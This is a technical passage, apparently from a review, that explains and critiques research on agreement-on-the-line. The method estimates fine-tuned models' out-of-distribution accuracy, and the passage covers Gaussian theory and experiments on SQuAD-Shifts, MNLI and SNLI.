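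### Why accuracy falls on a line for Gaussian data

The theory starts with a simple case. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of wᵀx. Given the class, y · wᵀx is Gaussian with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, and the prediction is correct whenever this number is positive. Therefore

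accuracy = Φ( wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw) )

The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves the ratio. Now suppose the shift multiplies the mean by α and the standard deviation in every direction by γ. The numerator grows by α and the denominator by γ, so

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

This holds for every w, whatever the training method. For example, if α/γ = 0.6, any classifier with 85% ID accuracy has 73% OOD accuracy.

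The line passes through the origin, unlike most of the lines measured on real data, because a classifier that guesses between two classes scores 50% before and after the shift, which is 0 on the probit scale. With ten classes, guessing scores 10%, or −1.28 on the probit scale. A line through (−1.28, −1.28) with the slope measured on CIFAR-10.1, 0.842, has an intercept of −0.20, compared with a measured −0.216. The same calculation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNetV2 gives −0.17, compared with a measured −0.309, so chance accuracy explains only part of the pattern.

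Miller, Taori and colleagues proved a more general result for classes that spread equally in all directions, with standard deviation σ. Their shift also pushes the mean by a distance β in a random direction. With probability 1 − δ, the OOD accuracy on the probit scale then lies within

(β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

of the line, where d is the number of input dimensions. The square root is 0.12 for 500 dimensions and 0.009 for 100,000, if δ is 5%. The deviation shrinks because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed w, so the push rarely helps or hurts a given classifier.

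Two assumptions matter for foundation models. First, the random direction must be independent of the classifier. Miller, Taori and colleagues note that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, in which case pretrained models can lie above the line. Second, the covariance can change in size but not in shape. The same group tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the accuracy line was much tighter when the noise had the same covariance as the images (R² of 0.93 against 0.44). Baek and colleagues repeated the experiment for agreement and also found a stronger trend with the matching noise.

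### When agreement follows the accuracy line

A scale shift puts the accuracy of all linear classifiers on a line, but agreement needs more. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, worked out the extra conditions. Two classifiers agree when w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx have the same sign. Within a class these two numbers are jointly Gaussian, so agreement depends only on the two ID accuracies on the probit scale, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between the two numbers:

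ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter call ρ the similarity score. It is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights after adjusting for the directions in which the data vary. A scale shift multiplies p₁ and p₂ by the slope m = α/γ and leaves ρ unchanged. Agreement has no simple closed form, so Baek et al. computed it numerically.

The table below applies their formula to two classifiers that both have 85% ID accuracy, with m = 0.6.

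| Similarity score ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement needed to match the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5% | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.8 | 88.2% | 83.2% | 76.2% |

If classifiers make unrelated errors, their agreement drops too much under distribution shift, and a team would underestimate their accuracy. Agreement drops too little when the classifiers are too similar, which is the failure Saxena and colleagues saw with data ordering and subsetting. In this case, the accuracy and agreement lines match when ρ is about 0.3.

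Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter searched over model pairs with ID accuracies from 50% to 97.7% to find which similarity scores keep agreement within 0.05 of the accuracy line on the probit scale. For small shifts, with m above 0.8, a fairly wide range works. As the shift grows, the range narrows and moves towards zero. The models must therefore be dissimilar enough, and their similarity scores must be close together, because pairs with very different scores won't lie on one line.

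Do trained classifiers meet these conditions? Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter model a classifier that has gone through some training as a mix of two parts:

w = a · w* + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here w* is the best possible classifier, and ε is a random starting direction perpendicular to it. Training moves a from 0 towards 1. This is a simplification, because real training doesn't follow a straight line from the start to the optimum. But in their simulations, logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent had the same distribution of similarity scores as these mixtures.

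If the classes spread equally in all directions, the expected similarity of two such classifiers is

a₁a₂ = p₁p₂ / p*²

where p* is the accuracy of the best classifier on the probit scale. Suppose the best classifier is 97% accurate. Two classifiers with 85% accuracy then have an expected similarity of about 0.30, which is what the example above requires. If the best classifier reaches only 90%, the expected similarity is 0.65, and agreement falls too slowly. Two models close to the ceiling of a task have to resemble each other.

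Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter give a formula for how accurate the best classifier should be, which works out to about 98% at m = 0.9 and 99.7% at m = 0.4. The formula relies on a rough fit to their numerical results, and 97% is enough in the example, but larger shifts clearly require an easier ID task. At m = 0.2, even their simulated mixtures did not show matching lines.

They also prove that similarity scores stay close to their expected value in high dimensions. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most b₁b₂ · √(2 log(2/δ)/(d − 1)), which in 500 dimensions is at most 0.12 for δ = 5%. The result depends on the data varying in many directions. When a few directions carry most of the variance, the scores scatter widely and agreement stops following a tight line. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter found this pattern in CLIP features too. The CIFAR-10C corruptions with the weakest agreement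 lines, mostly noise, had features concentrated in fewer directions.

The model also shows why a shared starting head is harmful, although Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter don't work out this case. If two runs have the same ε, their similarity is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. For two equally accurate classifiers this is a² + b² = 1, so they are identical in the model. Real runs that share a starting head do differ, but only because of their data order. With separate random starts, the second term averages to zero.

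The theory may also explain why Saxena and colleagues found agreement-on-the-line in linear classifiers on CLIP features, while Baek and colleagues did not find it in linear classifiers trained on pixels. Linear classifiers separate the classes much better on CLIP features than on pixels, so p* is higher and two models of a given accuracy can be less similar. This explanation is inferred from the formula for expected similarity and not from an experiment.

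Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter also address false alarms in the other direction, where agreement lies on a line and accuracy doesn't. They consider the classifier that falls furthest below the accuracy line and show that agreement must deviate too, by at least a certain fraction of that shortfall:

Φ(m · √(p*² − p²)) − Φ(−m · √(p*² − p²))

where p is the ID accuracy of that classifier on the probit scale. For m = 0.6, a best classifier at 97% and a bad one at 85%, the fraction is about 65%. They present this as a guarantee against false positives. However, the bound covers only one of three terms that make up the deviation in agreement, and the other two come from the scale shift itself and from changes in the covariance. In principle these terms could cancel it. The bound also applies to the Gaussian setting, where a shift cannot relabel the inputs arbitrarily.

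### Lines with the same slope but different intercepts

Lee and colleagues reach a less favourable result in a different setting. They study random features regression, using a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer is trained. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the target is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the shift changes only the covariance. Error is the squared difference between the prediction and the target, and disagreement is the squared difference between two predictions, with no probit transform applied to either.

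Their theorem applies when the input dimension, the number of training examples and the network's width all grow in proportion, the network has more features than training examples, and training uses no regularisation. OOD disagreement is then an exact linear function of ID disagreement, with the same slope as for error. The slope depends on the covariances of the ID and OOD data and on the network's activation function.

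The disagreement and error lines can have different intercepts. When two networks train on the same examples with different random first layers, the disagreement intercept is zero, while the error intercept depends on the amount of noise in the targets. Using the disagreement line to estimate error would then give the right differences between models, but all the estimates could be off by the same constant, which can't be corrected without knowing the noise. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter obtain matching intercepts in their setting because random two-class classifiers score 50% on both kinds of data.

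Lee and colleagues also show that the linear relation holds when two networks have different first layers, whether or not they share training data, but fails when they share a first layer and differ only in their data. The relation becomes approximate with regularisation and disappears when there are fewer features than examples.

The shared first layer in the theorem is only loosely comparable to data subsetting on CLIP. Both combine common features with different data, and agreement-on-the-line fails in both. But all linear probes on one base model share their features, including those with random heads, for which agreement-on-the-line holds. The theorem's second layer is the direct solution of a least-squares problem, so it has no starting weights for random heads to vary. The failures also differ, since Saxena and colleagues found a straight agreement line with the wrong slope, whereas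 Lee and colleagues prove that there is no straight line.

### How far the theory reaches language models

Neither theory covers a fully fine-tuned language model, because both assume that training changes only a final linear layer, and full fine-tuning also changes the features. The account of Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter fits best for a linear probe on frozen features in a two-class text task. It fits extractive question answering less well, because the model chooses among N × N spans and F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Fine-tuning with a very small learning rate may keep the features close to the base model's, which would make the linear case a reasonable approximation, but nobody has proved this.

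There is better evidence that the Gaussian part of the theory suits language models. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained two-class linear probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. For each pair of datasets, they compared a probe trained on one with a reference probe trained on the other, using a cosine closely related to the similarity score ρ.

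This cosine predicted how well the probe transferred, as measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A linear fit between this cosine and AUROC had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the R² for ordinary cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06. Ying and colleagues derive the near-linear relation by assuming that each class is Gaussian after projection onto the probe, which is a much weaker assumption than Gaussian activations. They found that the projections were largely Gaussian in practice.

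Their method needs labelled OOD data to train the reference probe, so it can't replace ALine. They also did not measure agreement between probes with different random starts, the quantity ALine depends on. Their results make the Gaussian formula for accuracy more credible on language-model features, but don't show whether random heads give the right similarity scores on those features.

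## Question answering with one base model

Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparison of random heads, data ordering and data subsetting on language models. Their main task was extractive question answering, in which a model answers by picking a stretch of text from a passage. They fine-tuned models on SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, and tested them on text from other sources.

### SQuAD and its four new test sets

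Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from a list of 10,000 prominent English Wikipedia pages and kept 23,215 of their paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph, 107,785 in total. For example, one paragraph describes rain, snow and hail falling under gravity. A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". About a third of the answers are names of people, places and other entities, and another third are common noun phrases such as "property damage". A fifth are dates and other numbers. The training set covers 80% of the articles.

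Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets, which Saxena and colleagues call SQuAD-Shifts. Three use newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews, and the fourth uses new Wikipedia questions as a control. For each set, the table shows the average F1 loss of more than 100 SQuAD models and the line, fitted on raw F1, that relates their new scores to their original ones.

| Test set | Source of the passages | Questions | Average F1 loss | Slope | R² |
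|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 48 unused articles from the same list | 7,938 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | Home and kitchen reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Miller, Krauth and colleagues also matched passage lengths to those in SQuAD. The small loss on the new Wikipedia questions shows that writing new questions did not by itself make the test much harder, so most of the loss on Reddit and Amazon comes from the change in the text.

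Reddit and Amazon are also the most informative test sets for agreement, because errors in the estimate only become visible when accuracy drops a lot. When fine-tuned copies are too alike, the estimate shows almost no loss of accuracy. This is nearly correct on the new Wikipedia questions, so even a badly chosen group of models gives a good estimate there.

Individual models can be far from the line even when most are close to it. XLNet and a variant, XLNet-123, had almost the same SQuAD scores, but XLNet lost nearly ten points on the New York Times questions, substantially more than XLNet-123. ALine-S would give both models nearly the same estimate. Extra training data can also move a model off the line. Delphi, trained on five other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, so ALine-S would underestimate its scores there.

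### Picking spans and comparing them

For a passage of N tokens, the base model produces N feature vectors h₁, …, h_N. The span head consists of two weight vectors of the same length, v_s for the start of the answer and v_e for the end:

start score of token i = v_s · hᵢ

end score of token j = v_e · hⱼ

A softmax turns the N start scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a second softmax does the same for the end scores. The probability of a span is the probability of its start times the probability of its end.

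Suppose a review contains the sentence "The lid is a bit noisy at first", and the question is whether the kettle is noisy. A model gives "a" a start probability of 0.5 and "noisy" 0.4. For the end, it gives "noisy" 0.6 and "first" 0.3. The most probable span is "a bit noisy", at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, followed by "noisy" alone, at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A small change in the scores could reverse that order.

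Now suppose that a second fine-tuned copy answers "noisy at first". Exact match would count this as complete disagreement, but F1 doesn't. Without the article, the first answer has two words and the second has three, and they share one. If the second answer is the reference, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so

F1 = 2 · (1/2 · 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

Either model's answer can serve as the reference, because switching them swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. Agreement is the average F1 over all questions.

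Accuracy is a more generous measure than agreement here, because it scores a model's answer by its best match among at least three human answers, while agreement compares it with a single answer from another model. ALine only requires the accuracy and agreement lines to match, so this difference is harmless if it is about the same on ID and OOD data.

Baek and colleagues had already tested F1 agreement on the shift from SQuAD to Amazon reviews, using 99 models that different teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The R² was 0.89 for accuracy and 0.94 for agreement, both below the 0.95 they required for a strong linear relation on images. ALine-D was still off by only 2.8 F1 points on average. But those models had many different architectures and training procedures, so they had more reasons to disagree than copies of one base model do.

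### Three base models

Saxena and colleagues started from GPT2-Medium, an OpenAI language model with about 350 million parameters, and OPT-125M, a smaller one from Meta. They fine-tuned 450 models from these two for their language experiments, and also ran the question-answering comparison on BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. They updated all the weights because training only the span head on frozen features produced models that answered poorly.

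Runs lasted up to 20 epochs, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for GPT2-Medium and BERT and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for OPT-125M. Developers commonly fine-tune such models with learning rates of around 10⁻⁵, which is 25 to 50 times higher. The results therefore concern fine-tuned models that stay unusually close to their base model, which is the hardest case for agreement-on-the-line.

The table gives the MAPE of ALine-D. The models with random heads and different data orders trained on all of SQuAD, and each data-subsetting model trained on its own 10% sample.

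| Base model | Test set | Random heads | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium | Amazon | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| GPT2-Medium | Reddit | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| OPT-125M | Amazon | 6.54% | 11.37% | 11.15% |
| OPT-125M | Reddit | 5.43% | 8.70% | 9.65% |
| BERT | Amazon | 14.70% | 16.55% | 22.13% |
| BERT | Reddit | 8.62% | 9.16% | 18.64% |

Random heads have the lowest error in all six rows. The advantage is large enough to matter for GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. If a model's true F1 on Amazon is 60, an error of 6.34% is just under four points, and an error of 10.30% is about six. On Reddit, GPT2-Medium's error with random heads is little more than a third of its error with data ordering. With data ordering and subsetting, agreement lay closer to the diagonal than accuracy did, as in the CLIP experiments.

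The BERT results are much weaker evidence for random heads. Data ordering is only 1.85 percentage points worse on Amazon and 0.54 points worse on Reddit. Random heads did give the smallest errors for BERT, as Saxena and colleagues report, but they give no error bars, and gaps this small could easily come from chance. The errors for BERT are also high. Assuming that the BERT-Large baseline had lost no performance on Amazon would have been wrong by 14.7%, the same error that ALine-D made with random heads. The lightly trained BERT models were probably weaker than that baseline, and weaker models tend to lose more under this shift, so assuming no loss would probably have been worse for them. Even so, an estimate with a 15% error is not much use for deciding whether to release a model.

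The experiments do not explain why BERT behaves differently. Its learning rate, batch size and maximum number of epochs were the same as GPT2-Medium's.

Saxena and colleagues note that the three sources of diversity differ less under full fine-tuning than in linear probing. They suggest that the source matters less the further the copies move from the base model. The language results fit this, but the CLIP results fit it poorly, since full fine-tuning raised CLIP's data-ordering error from 37% to 70%.

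### Why a tiny head can matter

GPT2-Medium represents each token by 1,024 numbers, so its span head has only 2,048 of the model's 350 million weights. Every run updates the whole model, so it seems odd that varying the head's weights has more effect than shuffling the data.

A rough calculation from the training settings suggests an answer, although Saxena and colleagues did not test it. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's update so that one step rarely moves the weight by more than about the learning rate. SQuAD has more than 85,000 training questions, so 20 epochs with a batch size of 32 take about 54,000 steps. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a weight can move by at most about

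54,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.011

over the whole of training, and most weights move less because their updates change direction along the way. The usual random starting weights for a head on GPT2 or BERT have a standard deviation of 0.02. If Saxena and colleagues used this convention, much of the trained head is still the random head it started from.

Since the head barely moves, fine-tuning mostly has to change the base model's features so that the right tokens score highly on the head's random directions. Runs with different heads must change the features in different ways, while runs that share a head adapt to the same directions, whatever the order of their data. This could explain why the starting head matters so much for GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. It doesn't explain BERT, where the same calculation gives the same limit on how far the head moves.

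The calculation also implies that random heads should lose their advantage at ordinary learning rates. At 10⁻⁵, a weight could move 50 times as far, and training could replace the starting head entirely. Saxena and colleagues varied the learning rate for linear probes on CLIP but report no such test for question answering.

### Smaller samples and fewer trainable weights

The data-subsetting models in the table differ from the others in more than their source of diversity. They trained on a tenth of the data, so they took a tenth as many steps per epoch. For OPT-125M and BERT, Saxena and colleagues compensated by raising the learning rate tenfold, to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁶ given for language models in the main text of *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. For GPT2-Medium, they raised it only about threefold, to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷.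 With the same batch size, the GPT2-Medium subsetting models could therefore move only about a third as far from the base model as the other GPT2-Medium models.

Lighter training may explain part of GPT2-Medium's large subsetting errors. It can't fully explain why subsetting does badly, because BERT's subsetting models had the full tenfold increase and still had the largest errors in both BERT rows.

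For a fairer comparison, Saxena and colleagues repeated their CLIP control, in which all three groups train on samples of the same size. They used 50% and 10% of the data for GPT2, and 50%, 30% and 10% for OPT-125M and BERT. There is no subsetting group at 100%, since every model would see the same questions. These results appear only as plots, so it is unclear how much of the gap between subsetting and the other sources comes from training on less data. The comparison between random heads and data ordering does not have this problem, because both groups trained on the same data at the same learning rate.

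Besides LoRA, Saxena and colleagues tested two methods that train even fewer weights. IA3 multiplies some of the model's internal activations by learned scaling factors, and BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. They applied all three methods to GPT2 and compared agreement on SQuAD with agreement on Reddit questions. With random heads, the agreement lines for all three aligned with the line for full fine-tuning. Agreement-on-the-line held with random heads but not with data ordering or data subsetting.

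This test covers one base model and one shift, again without estimation errors. Still, the result suggests that random heads work even when fine-tuning doesn't update every weight, which is useful to the many teams that use LoRA to save memory. It also fits the idea that disagreement comes mainly from the head, because BitFit leaves nearly all of the base model unchanged.

### When the model writes its own answer

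Many language models answer questions by writing text one token at a time rather than selecting a span. They reuse the output layer from pretraining, which scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Because they need no new head, there is no random head initialization to vary.

Saxena and colleagues tested this version of the task with GPT2. They joined the passage, question and answer into one text and trained the model to predict the answer's tokens, followed by a line break to mark the end. At test time they scored the text the model wrote before the line break by F1, as in the extractive task.

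In place of random heads, they varied LoRA's starting weights. In LoRA's added product BA, only A starts at random. All runs still begin as exact copies of GPT2, but the random A affects what they learn. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes B from zero to −ηGAᵀ and leaves A unchanged. The full matrix then changes by

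ΔW = −ηGAᵀA

Without LoRA, the step would be −ηG. The factor AᵀA limits the change to a few input directions, determined by the random A. Runs with a different initial A change the model along different directions, while runs that share an A begin with the same ones. So there was some reason to expect the random A to play the same role as the random head in extractive question answering.

However, agreement-on-the-line appeared with all three sources of diversity. The table gives the errors of ALine-S as MAPE, with the average error in F1 points in brackets. The subsetting models were trained on 50% of the data this time.

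| Test set | Random LoRA weights | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13.93% (3.54) | 12.05% (2.96) | 16.43% (3.12) |
| Reddit | 6.60% (1.70) | 6.57% (1.77) | 10.08% (2.05) |
| New Wikipedia | 4.88% (1.29) | 5.91% (1.65) | 7.47% (1.78) |
| New York Times | 5.06% (1.48) | 5.41% (1.52) | 8.32% (1.66) |

The original table of average errors has the wrong unit in its heading, "MAE (%)". The values make sense only as fractions. The first Amazon value is 0.0354, which corresponds to an error of 13.93% relative to the true score. If 0.0354 were a percentage, the models' true F1 would be about 0.25 out of 100. As a fraction, it is 3.54 points.

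Data ordering did as well as random LoRA weights on Reddit and better on Amazon, the two sets where a wrong slope would be easiest to see. Subsetting had the highest MAPE on every set. When errors are measured in points, most of its disadvantage disappears, and it beat random LoRA weights on Amazon. The subsetting models probably had lower true scores, which inflate a relative error like MAPE.

The generative models scored much lower than the extractive ones, so the same relative error is fewer points. That is why an error of 12% to 16% on Amazon can count as a success here, when an error of 10% to 17% for data ordering counted as a failure in the extractive experiments. Dividing the error in points by the MAPE suggests typical true scores of roughly 25 on Amazon and 26 on new Wikipedia questions with random LoRA weights. This calculation gives extra weight to the weakest models, many of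 which probably come from early in training, so the average is likely somewhat higher. Even so, these are poor question-answering models. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that a logistic regression reached 51.0 on SQuAD itself in 2016.

### Does the larger output space explain the difference?

Saxena and colleagues attribute the result to the number of possible answers. They argue that a search space of all tokens "already provides enough diversity among models", so it no longer matters how the runs differ.

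Generating an answer has a larger output space than selecting a span from the passage. A passage of 150 tokens has 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs of start and end positions. GPT2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 127 trillion possible three-token answers. The model can also generate words that don't appear in the passage.

But the number of possible answers is a weak explanation on its own. An extractive model already has 22,500 spans to choose from, so two models that made unrelated mistakes would almost never pick the same wrong one. Copies that share a starting head agree too often because they have learned nearly the same thing, and more options don't help if both prefer the same one. Fine-tuning on SQuAD also teaches a generative model to copy phrases from the passage, which brings its likely answers back towards the same spans.

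A better version of the explanation is that a generative model conditions every later token on the first one it chooses. If two runs are nearly tied between two first tokens, a tiny difference between the runs can lead to entirely different answers. A span model chooses the start and the end separately, so a small difference might move one boundary by a few words and still leave a high F1 overlap. Generative runs could therefore disagree more than span runs. But agreement must also fall by the right amount between ID and OOD data, and it isn't obvious why generating token by token would produce the right slope.

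The generative models also trained much more heavily. Their learning rate was 10⁻⁴, 500 times the rate for the extractive GPT2-Medium models, and they trained for up to four epochs with a batch size of 16, or about 21,500 steps. By the same rough calculation as before, a LoRA weight could move by up to about 2, compared with 0.011 for a weight in the extractive runs. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because LoRA weights affect the model only through the product BA and usually need a higher learning rate. Still, the generative copies very likely moved further from their base model than the extractive ones did. The source of diversity made little difference in networks trained heavily from scratch, so heavier training could produce the generative result even if the output space had no effect.

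LoRA alone probably isn't the cause, because GPT2 with LoRA still needed random heads in the extractive experiments. Another possible cause is the generative models' low scores, since models far below the ceiling of a task can make many different mistakes. In the Gaussian theory of Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, the expected similarity of two classifiers falls as their accuracy falls.

Three experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would train extractive models with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to see whether data ordering starts to work, and the second would train generative models at a very low learning rate to see whether data ordering stops working. The third would restrict the generative model's output to spans from the passage, which would shrink the output space without changing the training. Saxena and colleagues report none of these, so heavier training is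 at least as plausible an explanation as theirs.

Both explanations support varying LoRA's starting weights and the data order together when fine-tuning a generative model. This requires no extra training runs, since a team has to train several copies anyway. This comparison used only GPT2, so it is unclear whether varying both is enough for larger and more accurate generative models.

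## Text classification with one base model

A text classifier picks one label from a short list, whereas a generative model can write almost any answer and an extractive model can choose among thousands of spans. Saxena and colleagues repeated their comparison of random heads, data ordering and data subsetting on natural language inference, which has only three labels.

### Premises, hypotheses and two shifts

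In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, use the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be fully grown and may not be chasing anything.

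These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. The premises are photo captions. Crowdworkers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the three labels are almost equally common and random guessing is right about a third of the time.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of text. The training data covers only five of these: fiction, government documents, articles from Slate magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The MNLI-Matched test set covers the same five, and MNLI-Mismatched covers the other five: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising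 letters, academic non-fiction and short pieces about language.

Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI and used MNLI-Mismatched and SNLI as OOD test sets. SNLI is much further from the training data. Its premises average 14 words, compared with 22 in MNLI, and describe concrete scenes, so they rarely involve beliefs, obligations or the order of events.

The estimate also depends on the labels meaning the same thing in both corpora, because agreement between models cannot reveal a change in the correct answers. In natural language inference, the correct label can depend on whether the two sentences are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if they describe the same event but are neutral if they might describe different ones.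 The instructions for both corpora mostly remove this ambiguity by tying the hypothesis to the scene or event in the premise, so *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) assumes that the label definitions are the same. The labels are also about equally reliable, since an individual annotator's label matches the majority label 88.7% of the time in MNLI and 89.0% in SNLI.

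### Why MNLI-Mismatched is uninformative

Williams and colleagues trained three older models on MNLI and tested them on all three test sets. The first adds up word vectors, the second is a recurrent network (BiLSTM), and the third, ESIM, was among the best models for SNLI at the time.

| Model trained on MNLI | MNLI-Matched | MNLI-Mismatched | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 64.8% | 64.5% | 51.5% |
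| BiLSTM | 66.9% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% | 60.7% |

The models lost at most 0.3 points on MNLI-Mismatched, but between 11.6 and 16.1 points on SNLI. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on it, so SNLI is not a harder task in itself. ESIM's accuracy varied more among the training genres than between the two MNLI test sets. It ranged from 67.9% on Slate articles to 74.8% on government documents, and its accuracy on all five unseen genres fell within that range.

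When accuracy hardly changes, almost any group of models gives a good estimate, as with the new Wikipedia questions for SQuAD. Suppose a team has two groups of fine-tuned copies, all 72% accurate on MNLI-Matched. The copies in one group are nearly identical and agree on 95% of the inputs, while the copies in the other agree on 75%. If the new genres are no harder, agreement probably changes little in either group. Both agreement lines then run along the diagonal, and ALine correctly estimates 72% for both.

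On SNLI, where ESIM's accuracy fell to 61%, the estimate for the nearly identical copies would probably stay near 72%, while the more varied copies could produce a line with the right slope. The Gaussian theory of Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter leads to the same conclusion, because when its slope m is 1, agreement stays the same however similar the classifiers are.

A team could skip the agreement measurements and assume that OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy. For the three older models, this assumption has a MAPE of about 0.25% on MNLI-Mismatched and 25% on SNLI. Saxena and colleagues report that ALine-D has an error of 0.55% on MNLI-Mismatched for models fine-tuned from several base models. This is not evidence that the method works, because assuming equal accuracy also gives a low error on that dataset.

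Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy barely drops on MNLI-Mismatched because the shift is small, but they also present the result as a sign that agreement-on-the-line holds whatever the size of the shift. A test on a small shift can reveal some failures, such as copies that disagree much more on new text while their accuracy stays the same, but it cannot reveal copies that are too alike, which is the main worry with light fine-tuning. The paper's comparison of the three sources of diversity reports errors only for SNLI, which is the more useful test.

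### Errors on SNLI

The table gives the MAPE of ALine-D on SNLI. The models with random heads and different data orders trained on all of MNLI, and each subsetting model trained on its own 10% sample.

| Base model and training | Random heads | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, full fine-tuning | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |
| OPT-125M, linear probing | 5.4% | 12.4% | 8.6% |
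| GPT2-Medium, linear probing | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

With full fine-tuning, random heads have the lowest error, at 11.70%, but the advantage is modest. At a true accuracy of 60%, the three errors would be about 7.0, 9.2 and 9.3 points, and an estimate that is off by seven points is not much more useful for a release decision than one that is off by nine. Saxena and colleagues counted the data ordering results on both question-answering shifts with GPT2-Medium as failures, even though the errors there were lower than 11.70%.

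The GPT2-Medium probes are the clearest exception to the pattern in the earlier experiments. Data subsetting has the lowest error, but the errors of all three sources are within 1.4 percentage points of each other, which is less than one accuracy point at a true accuracy of 60%. There are no error bars, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Any of the three sources would have given a usable estimate.

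The OPT-125M probes look more like the CLIP probes. Data ordering has more than twice the error of random heads, close to the ratio for CLIP on CIFAR-10C. But in percentage points, all the gaps on SNLI are much smaller than on CIFAR-10C, where data ordering and subsetting were more than 20 points worse than random heads. This may be partly because the shifts differ in size, since a near-diagonal agreement line causes an error about as large as the drop in accuracy.

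Saxena and colleagues make a weaker claim, that only random heads produce agreement-on-the-line reliably, and a stronger one, that it cannot be observed in text classification and extractive question answering without them. The GPT2-Medium probes are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, because a method that fails when agreement has the wrong slope did as well with subsetting as with random heads. However, they describe random heads as showing the strongest agreement-on-the-line in the linear-probing experiments, and their plots may show a closer match between the lines than the errors suggest.

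The weaker form has better support. Across the CLIP, OfficeHome, question-answering and SNLI experiments, Saxena and colleagues report an error for each source in 15 comparisons where the model has a new head. Random heads had the lowest error in 14 and were 0.6 percentage points behind in the other. That makes them a sensible default, though the comparisons share base models and datasets, so they are not independent tests.

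The huge number of possible answers in generative question answering cannot be the whole reason every source worked there. If it were the main factor, the choice of source should matter most when there are only three possible labels. With three labels, the choice matters a good deal for the OPT-125M probes but hardly at all for the GPT2-Medium ones.

### Does the source matter less when the base model moves?

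OPT-125M is the only language model for which Saxena and colleagues report SNLI errors under both linear probing and full fine-tuning. Its results partly fit their suggestion that the source of diversity matters less the further the copies move from the base model. Data ordering has 2.3 times the error of random heads in linear probing, but only 1.3 times in full fine-tuning.

However, the errors moved closer together because the error for random heads rose more, from 5.4% to 11.70%, while the error for data ordering rose from 12.4% to 15.40%. Networks trained from scratch give a matching line with every source, but here full fine-tuning made every source less accurate, and it doubled the error for random heads on CLIP. Saxena and colleagues may be right about the gap between sources, but how a team builds its group of models still matters.

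The cause of the rise in errors is unclear. Part of it could come from MAPE itself, if the fully fine-tuned models were less accurate on SNLI than the probes. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so a line may fit the copies' accuracies less well.

### Conflicting learning rates

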